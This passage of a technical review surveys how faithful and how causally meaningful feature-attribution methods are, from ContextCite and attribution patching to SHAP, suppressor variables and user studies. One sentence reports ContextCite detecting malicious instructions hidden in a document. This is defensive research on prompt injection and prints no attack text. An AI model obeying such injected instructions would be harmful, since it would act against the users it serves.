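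To test the alternatives fairly, they trained complete networks to make similar predictions with different weights. They succeeded, but the weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's did. They then gave each set of weights to a simple classifier that sees one word at a time. On film reviews, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. But on notes about anaemia, the alternative weights did as well as the originals.

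This shows that attention usually finds words that help predict the label. But the simple classifier, like a network retrained for ROAR, is a different model from the original network, so the result does not show that the original network relied on those words. *Explainability for Large Language Models*, a 2023 survey, said the dispute still seemed unlikely to end soon. Both 2019 papers studied small recurrent networks, so their numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

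### Removing sentences from the context

When a language model answers a question about documents in its prompt, a user may want to know which sentences led to the answer. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) distinguish the sentences that caused an answer from those that support it. For example, if a model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong date, that sentence caused the answer even though no sentence supports it.

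The method is LIME's regression with whole sentences as the features. It gives every copy of the context equal weight and fits log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model would give the same answer. The method needs few runs because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether ContextCite's coefficients could predict the effects of new random removals. On three datasets and two models, ContextCite matched or beat the gradient, the similarity between each sentence and the answer, and attention summed over all layers. Attention came close with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini, so a method that works on one model may not work on another.

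Like LIME on deletion tests, ContextCite has an advantage because its method resembles the test used to evaluate it. The advantage is fair here because the user wants to know what the model would have answered without certain sentences. The method is also useful for security. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in a document, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time.

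Linear functions have more trouble representing repeated information. If two sentences give the same date, an ordinary linear fit splits the credit between them, as it did in the example of the bank that accepts either of two features. It therefore wrongly predicts a drop when only one of the sentences is removed.

### Changing one concept in a review

Readers often care more about a concept than about particular words. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that each rewrite changed only one aspect (food, service, ambience or noise). A review that praised the lobster might now call it terrible, or not mention it. The originals and rewrites together made 15,089 texts. Five other people checked each text, and in 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

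The measured effect of a concept is the classifier's output for the rewritten review minus its output for the original. For a classifier built on the language model BERT, changing the food from bad to good raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, close to the 1.84-star rise in human ratings. Changing the service raised the predicted rating by 1.42 stars but human ratings by only 0.98. An explanation faithful to the classifier should give service an effect of 1.42 stars, even though this exaggerates its effect on human ratings.

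Abraham and colleagues compared the measured effects with the predictions of six explanation methods, including ConceptSHAP, which computes Shapley values for concepts. They also tried a simple method that runs the classifier on another real review with the desired combination of aspects and subtracts the output for the original review. This method was the best overall at predicting the direction and size of the effects. Only INLP, which removes a concept from the model's internal vectors, equalled it on direction.

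However, the simple method used information that ConceptSHAP did not have, namely the intended change and an estimate of the review's other aspects. ConceptSHAP assigns one value to the food in a given review, whether the rewrite makes the food bad or leaves it out. For reviews that praised the food, the measured effects of those two changes were −1.90 and −0.82 stars, so no single value could match both. The result is good evidence against using ConceptSHAP to predict the effect of a particular edit, but weaker evidence that its Shapley values are wrong as averages.

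### Estimating the effect of an internal change

Activation patching intervenes inside the model. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should continue with "Mary", and a second prompt with different names. The investigator runs the model on the original sentence but replaces one component's activation with its value from the second prompt. If M is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", a is the original activation and a + δ the replacement, the effect is

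Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Each component needs its own run, and a large model can have billions of components. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from the gradient:

Δ ≈ g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ, where gᵢ = ∂M/∂aᵢ at a

According to *AtP* (2024), attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts. It is a feature attribution in the ordinary sense, with activations as the features and the second prompt as the baseline.

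The estimate fails where the gradient changes between a and a + δ, just as the input gradient failed on a function that rises and then goes flat. Attention weights in language models are a common case. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a very small weight α becomes large only after the score behind it rises by about log(1/α). If α is 0.001 and the score rises by 7, the weight rises to about 0.52, but the gradient estimate is a rise of only 0.007.

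The errors can be large. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates were typically about twice as large as the measured effects and accounted for only 27% of their variation. One remedy is to average gradients at points between the two prompts, as Integrated Gradients does.

Mueller and colleagues scored these estimates against real interventions. They ranked the connections between a model's components by their attributions, kept a fraction of the connections and replaced the rest with their values from the second prompt. If the kept connections are the ones that matter, the logit difference should stay the same. The score is the average gap between the result and a perfect match, over fractions from 0.1% to 100%. Some of the results were:

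| Method (lower scores are better) | GPT-2 Small, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Attribution patching with averaged gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching with averaged gradients (activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

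All the attribution methods did far better than chance. The individual estimates could still be far off, because the test uses only the ranking of the connections. A method that doubled the size of every effect would still rank the connections perfectly.

Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest they ran it on too few examples because it is slow. They also point out that the effect of replacing one connection may not predict the effect of replacing many. Value Zeroing has the same weakness when features are redundant.

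Teams competed on the same benchmark in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked well, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of the error in attribution patching to the curvature of M, which one further calculation can estimate and correct for. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error. The estimates tend to be wrong for the same components across prompts, so an investigator can measure those few exactly and use attribution patching for the others.

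Attribution estimates still need to be checked on each new model. For π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and instructions, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between the effects estimated by attribution patching and the measured effects (0.089). Attribution patching predicted that changes to directions in the instructions would have the largest positive effect of any type of change, but the measured effect was negative.

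### SHAP on sparse autoencoder features

A single number in a layer's activations often responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each direction, also called a feature, corresponds to one recognisable concept. In MIB, however, intervening on these features was no better than intervening on the original activations for locating a variable such as the digit carried in an addition.

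In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether SHAP identifies the features that affect a model's output. They used GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features at the model's seventh layer. The texts were single sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative.

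GPT-2 predicts the next word and does not label reviews, so Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two probes, which are small classifiers that take internal activations as input. The probes, one linear and one a small neural network, predicted a sentence's sentiment from the features at its last token with accuracies of 76% and 74%. Xie and Al-Moubayed then explained the probes' outputs using SHAP, Integrated Gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the feature's difference from its baseline.

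Xie and Al-Moubayed intervened on GPT-2 itself, either setting a feature to zero (ablation) or adding to it (steering), and let the later layers recompute. They measured the change in the next-word logit difference, "wonderful" minus "awful". Because an autoencoder reproduces activations imperfectly, they compared each result with a run that passed activations through the autoencoder without editing them.

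For the linear probe, the three attribution methods are identical by definition. For the neural network probe, the rank correlations between them were 0.80 for Integrated Gradients and the gradient method, 0.62 for Integrated Gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 for SHAP and the gradient method. Their correlations with the measured effects of steering, over 116 features, were lower:

| Probe | Score given to each feature | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
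|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, Integrated Gradients or gradient method | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | The probe's own weight | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Neural network | Gradient method | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Neural network | Size of the probe's weights | −0.01 | – |

Four of these 11 correlations (0.28, 0.28, 0.26 and 0.41) remained significant after correction for multiple tests. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the experiment with ten random samples of 20 features, none remained significant after correction. They conclude that agreement between attribution methods is not evidence that the methods have found the features with causal effects.

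The results for direction are weaker evidence about SHAP than they appear. To preserve direction, Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed SHAP values over 2,000 sentences, instead of the usual absolute values. For the linear probe, this average equals the feature's weight times the difference between its mean on those sentences and its mean on 100 baseline sentences. Both samples come from the same dataset, so the true difference is about zero and the sign of the measured difference is largely due to chance. The probe's weight doesn't depend on this difference, which may be why only the weight predicted direction.

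Attributions for single sentences do not have this problem, and Xie and Al-Moubayed tested them on 100 sentences. Among the features active in a sentence, local SHAP values predicted the size of an ablation's effect no better than the global averages for the linear probe (0.20 against 0.29) and worse for the neural network (0.08 against 0.37). Local values predicted it much better than the averages when inactive features were included, but most features are inactive in any one sentence, and setting an inactive feature to zero does nothing.

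Among active features, local values still did better than global averages on direction, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.09 against −0.31 and −0.44. Most of this gap comes from the global averages' negative correlations. All 100 sentences share the same global averages, so one unlucky set of signs could have lowered the result for every sentence.

### Inserted and deleted sentiment

Low correlations could mean that the attributions are wrong or that the test cannot detect correct ones. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore made 100 pairs of sentences for each of two edits with a known effect. One edit deleted the only emotional word in a sentence, and the other added "it was" followed by an emotional word. The logit difference moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions and 70% of the insertions, so it is a usable but rough measure of sentiment.

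They then scored the attributions by AUROC, the probability that a changed feature ranks above a randomly chosen one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Edit | Local SHAP | Global SHAP | Linear probe's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.610 |
| Deletion | 0.520 | 0.509 | 0.503 |

SHAP recovered inserted sentiment well but hardly recovered deleted sentiment at all. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. They advise readers to expect attributions to reveal the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern with watermarks on photographs.

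The inserted word is also always next to the end of the sentence, while a deleted word can come from anywhere, and the attributions cover only the last token. The inserted clause is nearly the same in every pair, so it probably changes many of the same features each time. This would explain why the global scores, which are the same for every sentence, did exactly as well as the local ones. A fairer comparison would delete the same clauses that the researchers inserted.

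### A probe is not the language model

The experiment's most serious limit is that the attributions explain a probe while the interventions change GPT-2. Suppose two features are always active together, the probe uses one, and GPT-2's later layers use the other. SHAP would correctly give all the credit to the first, and steering that feature would have no effect on GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because they wanted to know which features matter to the language model. A low correlation therefore shows that explaining a probe is a poor way to find those features, but not that SHAP is unfaithful to the probe.

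Other studies support the distinction. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selected active features with large probe coefficients in GPT-2 and Google's Gemma models, and steered each by a small amount. The coefficients were typically over 100 times the effect per unit of steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) found that features that respond to a concept in the input are often poor at making Gemma 2 write about it. The features that steered well were those with a strong effect on the output.

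Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested only one small model, one autoencoder, one layer and one task, and measured sentiment by only two words. A direct test of SHAP would use it to attribute GPT-2's own logit difference to the autoencoder's features, then intervene on those features at the same token. Any remaining gap between the SHAP values and the intervention effects would come from the attribution method, or from comparing an average over many interventions with the effect of a single one.

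## Reading attributions as causes in the world

Ablation and steering can confirm that a model relies on a feature, but not that the feature causes the outcome the model predicts. A model learns whatever correlates with the outcome in its training data. The feature may be a cause, as smoking is of lung cancer, or a consequence, as a high temperature is of flu. The feature and the outcome may also share a cause, as ice cream sales and sunburn both increase with sunny weather. A faithful attribution gives the feature weight in all three cases, because the model relies on it.

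A real cause can also get no weight, as the season did in the model of slippery pavements.

*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in SHAP's own documentation, warns against assuming that SHAP shows decision makers which features to change to get a different outcome. Scott Lundberg, who helped introduce SHAP, co-wrote the article.

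### Suppressor variables

A model can even rely on a feature that has no connection with the outcome. Suppose one microphone records a speaker together with the noise of the room, and a second microphone records only the noise. If y is the speaker's signal and d is the noise, the two recordings are

x₁ = y + d
x₂ = d

The noise is independent of the signal, so the second recording alone is useless for predicting y. But x₁ − x₂ = y, so a model that subtracts the second recording from the first predicts the signal perfectly. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature.

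Suppose y = 1 and d = 2, so that x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, and all the averages are 0. The model is linear, so the marginal Shapley values are its two terms, +3 for x₁ and −2 for x₂, which sum to the correct prediction of 1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives the same numbers. Someone who reads them causally would conclude that the noise weakens the speaker's signal, but the noise has no effect on the signal. If d is −2 instead, the attributions are −1 and +2. The signal is still 1, but the noise now appears to be its main cause, and x₁, the only recording that contains the speaker's voice, appears to reduce it.

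Conditional Shapley values reduce this credit but don't remove it. Suppose y is 1 or −1 with equal chance, and d is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The expected output is 0 if neither recording is known or only x₂ = 2 is known, 0.64 if only x₁ = 3 is known, and 1 if both are known. The second recording therefore adds 0 when it is included before x₁ and 0.36 when it is included after, so it gets the average, 0.18, and the first recording gets the remaining 0.82.

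Haufe and colleagues described this problem in 2014 for linear models of brain recordings. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, a paper on which Haufe also worked, derived formulas for the attributions that many common methods give to a suppressor. In their setup, x₁ is the label (1 or −1) plus noise with standard deviation s₁, and x₂ is pure noise with standard deviation s₂. The two noises have a correlation of c. The best possible classifier gives x₁ and x₂ weights in the proportion

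1 : −c × s₁/s₂

so it uses x₂ whenever c is not zero. If s₁ is large compared with s₂, the suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the informative feature. Looking only at the top-ranked features is therefore no protection.

The gradient, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all assigned non-zero attributions to the suppressor, x₂. (The paper's formula for Integrated Gradients wrongly squares the feature values, but the correct attribution is also non-zero unless x₂ equals its baseline.) So did permutation importance, which measures how much a model's error rises when one feature's values are shuffled among the cases. Removal tests also favour attributing importance to x₂, since the classifier becomes less accurate without it. An earlier benchmark from the same group, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found that many popular methods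 performed poorly on simulated data with suppressors.

Counterfactual explanations have the same problem. In the microphone example, the output at (3, 2) is positive, and the nearest point where it stops being positive is (2.5, 2.5). The smallest change therefore includes raising x₂. As *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out, changing a suppressor can have no effect on the real target.

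A few methods did give the suppressor exactly zero. One, proposed by Haufe and colleagues, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the microphone example, the output is y, which varies with x₁ but is independent of x₂, so x₂ scores zero. Wilming and colleagues credit such successes to the methods' use of correlations in the data. Using those correlations can't be sufficient, because conditional Shapley values also use them and still give the suppressor a nonzero score.

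### Whether a suppressor deserves credit

The attributions are still faithful to the model, which does subtract x₂. If the second microphone failed, the prediction would be wrong by the amount of noise. An engineer who maintains the system needs to know this, and would not learn it from a method that assigned x₂ an attribution of zero.

Wilming and colleagues apply a different standard, under which a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. They argue that people assume such an association when told a feature is important. If people do assume this, labelling −2 as "importance" is misleading even though the number is correct. That would be a reason to change the label or explain it, but it wouldn't show that SHAP's description of the model is wrong.

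Association doesn't show whether a feature is a cause, either. Temperature is associated with flu without causing it, and a cause can have no association with its effect when considered alone. Suppose a staircase lamp has two switches and is lit when exactly one of them is up. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, knowing the position of one doesn't help predict whether the lamp is lit, even though flipping either switch always turns the lamp on or off. Wilming and colleagues studied only linear data and acknowledge that interacting features need further work.

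### When a causal reading is valid

Under some conditions, a model's response to a feature does equal the feature's effect in the world. The clearest case involves the partial dependence plot, an older relative of SHAP. To draw one for a feature T, an analyst sets T to a value t in every case, leaves the other features C as they are, and averages the model's output:

PD(t) = average over all cases of f(t, C)

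Causal inference has a formula for the average outcome if someone set T to t in the world, called the back-door adjustment:

E[ Y | do(T = t) ] = average over all cases of E[ Y | T = t, C ]

Zhao and Hastie (2021), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that these are the same formula. The two results match if f(t, C) is the true average outcome for cases with those features, so their first requirement is a model that predicts well.

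*Methods in causal inference. Part 1* gives two conditions that the back-door formula also places on C. No feature in C may be an effect of T, and C must block every back-door path, which is a path between T and Y with an arrow pointing into T. Most of these paths run through a common cause of T and Y, so the analyst usually has to measure the common causes and include them in the model.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a mild form of a disease and half a severe form. Their chances of recovery are:

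| | Mild | Severe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Without the drug | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.45 |

The drug raises the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points in both severe and mild cases. But doctors give it to 80% of severe cases and only 20% of mild ones, so 50% of treated patients recover, compared with 60% of untreated patients.

If a model is given both the treatment and the severity, its partial dependence plot for the drug rises from 0.45 to 0.65, and this increase of 0.2 is the true effect. The marginal SHAP values for the drug are +0.1 for treated patients and −0.1 for untreated ones, which also differ by 0.2. If the hospital didn't record severity, an accurate model would predict 0.5 for treated patients and 0.6 for untreated ones. The SHAP values for the drug would then be −0.05 and +0.05, and the drug would appear to harm patients. Both sets of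 attributions are exactly faithful to their models.

SHAP works as well as the plot here because the model has no interactions. When a model has interactions, each SHAP value includes a share of them, so the difference between two SHAP values may not equal the average effect.

Including too many features can also cause errors. If the drug works entirely by lowering fever, and the model also takes each patient's fever on the following day as an input, the partial dependence plot for the drug is flat. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) shows that partial dependence plots give only natural direct effects, which exclude effects that pass through other features. Causal Shapley values can include these indirect effects, but they require a causal order. The microphone example also violates the back-door conditions. Among recordings with x₁ = 3, more noise must mean less signal, so holding x₁ fixed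 links noise and signal, which are otherwise unrelated.

High overall accuracy may not be enough, because the plot uses predictions for mild cases treated with the drug as much as for severe ones. If doctors almost never gave the drug to mild cases, a model could predict badly for those patients and still be very accurate overall.

The hardest part is showing that C blocks every back-door path. According to *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020), observational data alone can neither verify nor refute this. The analyst whose hospital did not record severity has a model that predicts as well as its features allow, but cannot tell from the data or the attributions what is missing.

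### Simulated finance data with known causes

The 2025 preprint *Causal Pitfalls of Feature Attributions in Financial Machine Learning Models* tested how often attributions pick out real causes in simulated data. Each of its three tasks had two causal features and two or three non-causal ones. For stock returns, the non-causal features shared a hidden cause, such as market sentiment, with the returns. For loan defaults, they were proxies linked to default through social and economic conditions. For fraud, they were consequences of the fraud, such as the account being locked.

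The preprint trained two kinds of neural network and XGBoost, a popular program for gradient-boosted trees, but it reports detailed results only for XGBoost. Averaged over the three tasks, they were:

| Method | Causes among the two top-ranked features | Average attribution to causes, divided by that to other features |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost's built-in importance | 100% | 5.5 |
| SHAP | 98% | 3.8 |
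| Gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | 47% | 1.0 |

SHAP separated causes from the other features least clearly in the fraud task, where the two causes received 3.2 times as much attribution as the two consequences of the fraud. The consequences therefore received about 24% of the attribution. A bank could not prevent fraud by acting on them, because they occur after the fraud.

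In the last row, the three gradient methods have the same score as each other in every task, and those scores are what guessing would give: 50% when two of four features are causes, and about 40% when two of five are. Boosted trees produce outputs that change in steps, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere, and this row is not evidence about gradient methods.

The high scores for SHAP are also weak support for reading it causally. SHAP ranks features by how much the model uses them, so it puts the causes first if the simulation makes them the best predictors. If a proxy predicted the outcome better, the order could reverse. Calculating the score also requires knowing how many causes there are, and someone with real data would not know where in the ranking to stop. The preprint has a single author, used one random seed and has not been peer reviewed. Its advice to favour XGBoost with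 built-in importance or SHAP "when causal understanding is crucial" goes well beyond this evidence.

### How business researchers read SHAP and LIME

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business papers that made substantive use of SHAP (94%) or LIME (13%). In 42.5% of them, researchers treated attributions as facts about the data and not only about the model. They might write, for example, that a positive SHAP value means a variable promotes the outcome. Other papers used SHAP to identify which smartphone features customers prefer or what makes hotel guests satisfied.

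The rate was lower, 16.1%, in the 56 papers from leading journals, which implies about 54% in the rest. These figures depend on judgements about wording. Human coders and a language model classified the papers, and the researchers settled the disagreements. The researchers give a ranking of features by importance "in predicting" an outcome as an example of a problematic claim, though a generous reader could take it as a claim about the model alone. They also count any claim about the data, even if the paper doesn't call the relationship causal.

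To find out whether such readings are usually right, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each. They varied the number of features, how strongly they were correlated, the number of curved terms in the true formula, and the number of interaction terms, with three levels of each. For each dataset, they searched several kinds of model for the model that predicted best and then explained it.

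They scored the explanations on direction and strength. To score direction, they shifted one feature, held the others fixed and checked whether its SHAP value moved the same way as the true outcome. To score strength, they ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value, once for the trained model and once for the true formula, and correlated the two rankings.

The explanations often looked accurate on average, but some were badly wrong even when the model predicted well. Accurate explanations still required high predictive accuracy. Correlation between features caused most of the errors, while nonlinear terms and interactions had little practical effect. The Rashomon effect, in which equally accurate models rely on different features, also contributed.

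This test was easier than real research in two respects. The simulated outcome depended only on the recorded features and random noise, so unrecorded severity could not distort the model and no feature was a consequence of the outcome. The correct ranking also came from applying SHAP to the true formula, so any fault in SHAP as a measure of importance would affect both rankings and largely cancel out. Failures under these conditions are good evidence against treating a SHAP chart as proof of a relationship in the data.

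Wang and colleagues suggest training many models that predict about equally well and checking whether their attributions agree. In the simulations, agreement was strongly related to how well the explanations matched the truth, especially for strength. This check can help flag problems caused by correlated features, but it can't detect a missing common cause. The attributions from every accurate model trained without disease severity would wrongly show the drug as harmful.

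### Explanations of scientific models

Researchers in fields from neuroscience to economics now train a model, explain it and present the explanation as a discovery about the world. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation are not enough to justify this, however much either improves. Reliability measures how well the model's predictions match real outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the model. Neither measures whether the model works the way the phenomenon does.

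They support this with three cases. In the first, a model relies on a feature that predicts the outcome only in the training data, and testing the model on new data reveals this reliance.

In the second case, the misleading feature predicts the outcome in every population that researchers can test. A possible example is the way hospital staff position patients for a chest X-ray. If sick patients always lie differently from healthy ones, a model that uses the position and a model that uses the disease make identical predictions on every available image. An image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would separate the two models, but more images of the same kind cannot. To get such an image, researchers have to alter an X-ray or find a ward that positions everyone alike, and either step requires knowledge about the disease or the hospital that did not come from the model.

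In the third case, the model agrees with the phenomenon on every input and uses no misleading feature. Oh and Jin argue that the problem remains, because two models can compute the same function in different ways, and only one of them may work the way the phenomenon does. A scientist who has that model will believe something true, but only by luck, since the other model would have passed the same checks.

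The third case shows less than the first two. It succeeds for claims about mechanism, meaning how a cause produces its effect. But Oh and Jin also count "counterfactual organisation" as part of a phenomenon's structure, and for that it matters which inputs "every input" includes. The model x₁ − x₂ is right for every pair of recordings that occurs naturally, but wrong when someone feeds a false signal into the second microphone, because the prediction changes and the speaker's voice does not. A model that stayed right even when researchers intervened on its features would correctly predict what happens when each feature changes, however it computed the answer. A biologist choosing a gene to block might need no more than that. But showing that a model stays right under intervention takes experiments, so Oh and Jin's practical conclusion still holds.

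Oh and Jin also consider a model whose design already includes the right causal structure, so that a faithful explanation of the model also describes the world. They accept that this can work but point out that the causal knowledge came from the designer. This resembles Karimi's position that causal answers require a causal model, but Oh and Jin ask only what would justify a scientist's claim and do not define a good explanation by that standard.

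### Attributions as a source of hypotheses

Scientists can still use attributions as suggestions. Like Fleisher, *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) defends them as useful idealisations, provided that researchers know where they depart from the truth and validate them. Wang and colleagues recommend using SHAP to propose hypotheses and more rigorous methods to test them. ADIA Lab's *A Protocol for Causal Factor Investing* turns this into an investment procedure that first uses SHAP to help select variables and then applies an algorithm for discovering causal structure.

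Oh and Jin accept a version of this defence. They distinguish how a phenomenon might work from how it actually works, and allow attributions to contribute to an account of the first. Even then, they require that the suggested account fit existing theory, agree with evidence from better-understood systems, or be testable. The last condition excludes few suggestions, and its value depends on somebody doing the test.

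Oh and Jin describe a 2021 study in which DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images. Saliency maps highlighted some areas of the lungs, but also the edges of the images and the markers that radiographers place to show left and right. This suggested that the networks were using signs of where an image came from, since the positive and negative images came from different sources.

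The researchers tested the suggestion by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. On images from new hospitals, where the markers no longer correlated with the diagnosis, the networks lost about half their performance. The maps had led the researchers to a real fault but showed markers and lungs in the same way, so recognising the markers as suspicious took knowledge of radiology and of how the images had been collected.

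Researchers can test the hypothesis in this case by editing images because it is about the networks and their training data, but a hypothesis about the disease would need evidence from patients. Attributions also give an incomplete list of candidates, because they can assign credit only to recorded features. In the drug example, the hypothesis most worth testing is that doctors give the drug to sicker patients, but attributions would not suggest it if the model did not include severity as a feature.

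## Experiments on whether attributions help people understand a model

The researchers who exposed the fault in the COVID-19 networks were looking for faults and knew what a chest X-ray should show. Most people who receive an attribution lack these advantages, and researchers need experiments to find out whether the attribution helps them. Such experiments are uncommon in machine learning. Only 11% of the 617 explainability papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues reviewed included a study of users.

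These experiments measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse. Suppose a loan officer sees a credit model's score for an applicant and a SHAP chart explaining it. The chart might help her predict the model's score for the next applicant, notice that the model is wrong about this one, or make better lending decisions. It might also only make her feel that she understands the model. Even if she can predict every score, she may not know which ones are wrong, because that depends on the applicants as well as the model. And if the model is more accurate than she is, she may make better decisions by accepting its scores without understanding it.

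To isolate the effect of explanations, a study needs a comparison group that sees the same predictions without them. If the only comparison group has no AI help, any improvement could come from the predictions alone.

### Predicting what a model will do

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They worked with a neural network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or with one that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000.

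In one test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. In the other test, participants saw the model's prediction for a case and predicted its output for an edited copy, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. The model was wrong on half of the cases, so nobody could do well just by giving the true answer.

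LIME raised participants' accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from about 71% (95% confidence interval: 2 to 20 points). On film reviews it added 1 point, which could easily be chance. The other four methods, one of which combined LIME with three others, did not clearly help on either dataset. LIME's improvement on the income data was one of ten comparisons, and its p-value of 0.014 would not be significant after a standard correction for that many.

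LIME may have worked better on the income data because every case has the same features. The weight of one person's education can help people predict how the model will treat the next person, but reviews contain different words, so the weight of "funny" doesn't help with a review that lacks it.

Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model made its prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that participants predicted the model's output more accurately when they rated explanations higher. For film reviews, they estimated that a rating of 5 instead of 4 changed the chance of a correct answer by between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing how well people can use an explanation.

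*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) gave a similar task to a trained algorithm. After 16 training examples, the algorithm was 94% accurate with LIME and 82% without it, while the students were 82% accurate with LIME and 71% without it. The algorithm received the explanation of the case it had to predict, so the comparison doesn't show that the students missed information. Hase and Bansal had avoided that design because LIME's numbers can reveal the answer.

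Colin and colleagues ran a much larger test of image attributions in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022). About 1,150 online participants tried to learn how image classifiers made their decisions, with or without heatmaps. The heatmaps helped when a classifier used the background to tell wolves from huskies, but not on a set of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Common faithfulness scores were poor predictors of which methods helped people.

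### Noticing a model's mistakes

Even an exact description of a model can make its mistakes harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used two or eight features, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. The experiments had 3,800 participants.

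People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients predicted its output best. But seeing the coefficients did not lead people to follow the model more closely when that would have helped, and it made them worse at correcting the model's large errors on unusual apartments. The researchers suggest that the extra detail overloaded participants. A linear model's coefficients are faithful by construction, so unfaithfulness cannot explain this result.

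Technical training doesn't guarantee a correct reading either. Kaur and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), watched 11 data scientists use SHAP and a readable additive model to look for problems planted in a dataset, then surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the charts too much, and few could accurately describe what they showed. The study had no group working without the charts, so it can't show whether people would have done better or worse without them.

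*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from being misled by a biased model. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions and viewed chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician saw some cases without AI, some with a standard model and some with a systematically biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw image explanations of the predictions.

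| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Changes are measured against an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. For the biased model, explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The experiment therefore can't rule out a useful benefit, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave much of the lost accuracy unrecovered.

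The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, so they showed the model's fault. But the clinicians had to diagnose the patient in front of them and, unlike the COVID-19 researchers, could not test the model. A clinician who sees a highlight over a rib may not ask what it implies about the model.

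Clinicians may also fail to look at the explanation when they most need it. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) recorded where physicians looked during simulations in which an AI system gave safe or unsafe recommendations. The physicians paid much more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones, but this was not true of the four types of explanation shown with them. They also did not spend more time looking at the explanations they called useful.

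### Fraud and credit reviews with eight kinds of Shapley value

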